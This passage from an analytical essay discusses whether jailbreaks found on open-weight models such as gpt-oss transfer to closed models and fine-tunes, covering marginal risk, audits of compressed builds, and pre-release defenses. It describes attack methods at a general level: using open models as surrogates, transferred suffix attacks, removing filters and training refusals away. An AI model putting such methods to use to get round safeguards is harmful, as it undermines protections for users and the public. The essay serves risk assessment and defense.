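Tan and colleagues found that many jailbreaks survive light fine-tuning, so transfer matters most for companies that fine-tune an open-weight model and put the result online. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why such weaknesses are hard to remove. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it or recall the old one. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down,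 but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep and share their copy.

A weakness in a popular open model can also affect many products built on it at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this among the accident risks of open release. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which the House committee calls Zhipu. Their list of misuse and accident risks does not include jailbreaks that carry over from open models to closed ones.

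The evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer to closed models from the same developer is thin and mixed. Sharing a developer seemed to matter a great deal in Hofer and colleagues' agent experiment and not at all in *JailBound*, but the same-developer targets in both were open-weight models.

### Whether open weights expose closed models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that publishing weights helps attackers study systems they can't inspect. They conclude that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others." Their evidence is the suffix attack by Zou and colleagues (2023), which had appeared a few months earlier.

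Later policy reports repeat the argument without adding evidence of transfer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) makes it in the *Public Safety* chapter of its 2024 study of open weights, citing Seger and colleagues, who rely on an experiment by Zou and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues cite the same experiment directly when they write that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

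Later accounts of the attack changed some of its details. Seger and colleagues say the researchers developed it on Vicuna and Llama 2, and NTIA mentions only Llama 2. But Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco to find the suffixes they sent to hosted models. Seger and colleagues also list Claude among the models the attack works on, although even the best combination of suffixes succeeded on only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2.

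The experiment proves that open weights can help someone attack a closed model, but it doesn't show how much a particular release helps. Attackers had Vicuna in 2023 and have hundreds of open models now, so withholding gpt-oss would have removed only one possible surrogate. Seger and colleagues' argument would be strongest if gpt-oss were a much better surrogate for OpenAI's closed models than the alternatives. The shared tokenizer and training methods make that plausible, but testing it would require comparing jailbreaks from gpt-oss with jailbreaks from other open models on the same closed targets.

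Seger and colleagues also lean tentatively toward the view that publishing weights will help attackers more than defenders as AI models become more capable. They argue that openness often favors defenders in ordinary software because flaws are easy to find, patches usually fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the patches to everyone. With AI models, however, developers often don't understand the cause of a flaw, their fixes are partial, and many users of an open model never install them.

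Their point about delivering fixes applies fully to fine-tunes of an open model, but much less to closed models, which the developer can retrain or filter centrally. That fix may still be partial, and the developer can only make it after learning about the jailbreak.

### Marginal risk and its limits

Other researchers and officials ask how much a release adds to existing risks. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues as one source for this approach. NTIA's full study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), also uses it and defines marginal risk as the risk unique to open-weight models, relative to other existing technologies such as closed models. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it should never do so. It recommended that the government monitor the risks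 and prepare to act.

Neither the definition nor the conclusion depends on a transfer rate, but the same reasoning can apply to transfer. Suppose jailbreaks from existing open models already work on a closed model for 30 of 100 harmful requests. A new open model yields jailbreaks that work for 40, and 28 of those are requests that the existing jailbreaks already covered. The new model's transfer figure is 40%, but its release adds only 12 requests to what attackers can do:

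marginal gain = requests covered by old and new jailbreaks together − requests covered by old jailbreaks alone = 42 − 30 = 12

The transfer rates in the earlier experiments don't measure this gain. Xiang and colleagues came closest when they found that several attacks on different targets tended to succeed on the same requests. If jailbreaks from different surrogates overlap in the same way, the gain from adding a new surrogate is smaller than its transfer rate.

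Whether building a product on gpt-oss adds risk depends on which model the company would have used instead. A company that would otherwise have fine-tuned a Qwen model would have inherited Qwen's weaknesses. Choosing gpt-oss may raise or lower its risk, depending on which model is easier to jailbreak and how well each model's jailbreaks work after fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues judged that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the original gpt-oss. The researchers had retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably understated the worst that people could do with the other models.

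The main objection to this approach is that small increases add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many releases could each pass the test and together create a serious danger. Bengio and colleagues make this objection, and Wallace and colleagues accept it, advising developers to consider absolute risk as well. In the example above, five more releases that each add 12 requests would cover all the remaining 58. NTIA acknowledges that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone has developed or released a dangerous model, when it would be too late to recall the weights.

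### What defenders gain

Supporters of open release point out that defenders can study the weights too. NTIA expects this to help researchers find weaknesses, improve safeguards and check developers' claims. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and that some research on how models work requires access to their parameters. Much of what researchers know about transfer supports this view. Angell and colleagues needed the internals of 20 models to measure similarity, and Tan and colleagues needed released weights to fine-tune models and test a defense.

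But the benefit to closed models depends on the same transfer of jailbreaks that helps attackers. If few jailbreaks carry over from gpt-oss to a closed OpenAI model, attackers and defenders both learn little about that model by studying gpt-oss. Even those few help attackers more than defenders, because a defender who fixes them may still miss most of the closed model's other weaknesses.

Seger and colleagues accept that outside study is valuable but argue that developers can allow it without publishing weights, by giving selected researchers controlled access. That would let researchers look for weaknesses without giving the model to attackers. But the developer would decide who gets access and might not choose its critics. Public weights avoid that problem and let other researchers repeat an experiment even after the developer has withdrawn the model from its own service.

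### Audits of the wrong build

A safety test applies only to the version of the model the developer tested. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that developers often evaluate a model at full precision, release a compressed version and assume that the results still hold. Ferrara compressed several open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changing only the precision of the weights. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers on multiple-choice tests, but about a quarter of their answers to open questions contained unprompted stereotypes.

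These results make a stronger case for better tests than for blaming compression. The rate of stereotyped answers stayed between about 24% and 27% at every compression level, and Ferrara says that whether it rises with heavier compression depends on which judge scores the answers. Kadadekar gives stronger evidence for retesting, since compressed copies of Llama-3.2-1B lost most of their refusals. Ferrara's compressed models kept refusing, so a developer can't predict from one model whether another will need a new safety test.

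OpenAI avoided part of this problem by doing gpt-oss's refusal training in the same mostly 4-bit form it released, and the jailbreak results are for the released version. But Wallace and colleagues ran their retraining experiments on a near-final version, which they say had similar capabilities to the final one. People can also convert the released files into other formats that OpenAI never tested.

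Ferrara says that rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, increasingly rely on evaluations. He cites no provision in either law that specifies the precision of the tested model, and he proposes requiring evaluations to name the configuration that people will use. The developer of a closed model knows that configuration, but hosts choose it when the model is open, and most of the OpenRouter endpoints that stated their precision ran below 16 bits. The developer of an open model could list the builds it tested, and each host could report whether it runs one of them.

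Even the stated precision may be misleading. In the cases Ferrara examined, the labels on compressed models understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14. A published checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would identify the tested file more reliably than a label such as "4-bit".

### Chinese open models in American products

Many companies don't disclose which open model their product uses. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in a product without saying where it came from. The committee's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models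 for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The committee's finding matters for jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tunes, although its foreword doesn't discuss them and is mainly about Chinese influence, dependence on Chinese suppliers and hacking. If someone publishes a jailbreak for a Qwen or Kimi model, a company can check whether its product is vulnerable only if it knows that the product contains one of those models. A business that buys AI software from a supplier may not know. Products built on non-Chinese models such as gpt-oss would have the same problem.

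Disclosing the original model would also help attackers work out where to search for jailbreaks. The added risk is probably small, because attackers can often identify the original model from a fine-tune's replies anyway. Keeping the name secret mostly prevents customers from learning what they have bought. The committee estimates that if a company needs to replace the model, doing so can take months.

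### What a developer can do before release

A developer that expects people to compress its model can publish official compressed builds and test them the same way as the original. The tests cost little compared with training, and popular official builds would reduce how many people use untested ones. This would catch accidental losses like the ones Kadadekar found. It wouldn't stop anyone from training the refusals away, and there is little reason to expect it to affect transfer to closed models.

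Before release, the developer can also check whether jailbreaks transfer to its closed models. It has access to both the open and closed models, and can test the closed ones with filters off, to see how they respond on their own, and then with filters on, to see what an attacker would face. A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96 local successes. At the failure rates OpenAI reported for non-violent crime, getting these would take about 2,400 attempts with known jailbreaks on gpt-oss-20b (96 / 0.040) or 4,600 on gpt-oss-120b (96 / 0.021). These attempts would take a tiny fraction of the 2.1 million GPU-hours OpenAI used to train the larger model.

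The same test should include jailbreaks from open models that are already public, because the developer can't tell what the new release would add without that comparison. If the new model is an unusually good surrogate, the developer can strengthen the closed model before publishing the weights. The developer would have to repeat the test for every later closed model, because attackers will still have the weights. GPT-5 came out in the same month as gpt-oss, so a test on o4-mini alone would have been out of date almost immediately.

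Developers could try to reduce transfer by training the safeguards of their open and closed models differently. The AnchorRep experiments offer some support for this, since that kind of training blocked nearly all transferred GCG suffixes, though it did little against direct attacks with TAP. The models might still be similar in other ways, because they would share much of their original training data. Changing the closed model makes more sense, because the developer can keep adjusting it after the release. Weakening the open model's safeguards just to make it different would leave everyone who builds on it worse off.

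External filters work only while the person running the model leaves them on. Seger and colleagues note that users could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't rely on filters to prevent local misuse. Companies that host the model can still use filters, and the developer could help them by releasing a tested one with the weights. For closed models, filters may stop a transferred jailbreak on the subjects they cover, even if the developer doesn't know that it transfers.

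A developer that is still unsure can delay publishing the weights, since publication can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which increasingly large groups get access before the public does. Outside testers could use the early stages to look for jailbreaks that transfer to fine-tunes and closed models. The developer would need to keep the weights on its own machines during these stages, because shared weights can leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked a week later, according to Seger and colleagues.
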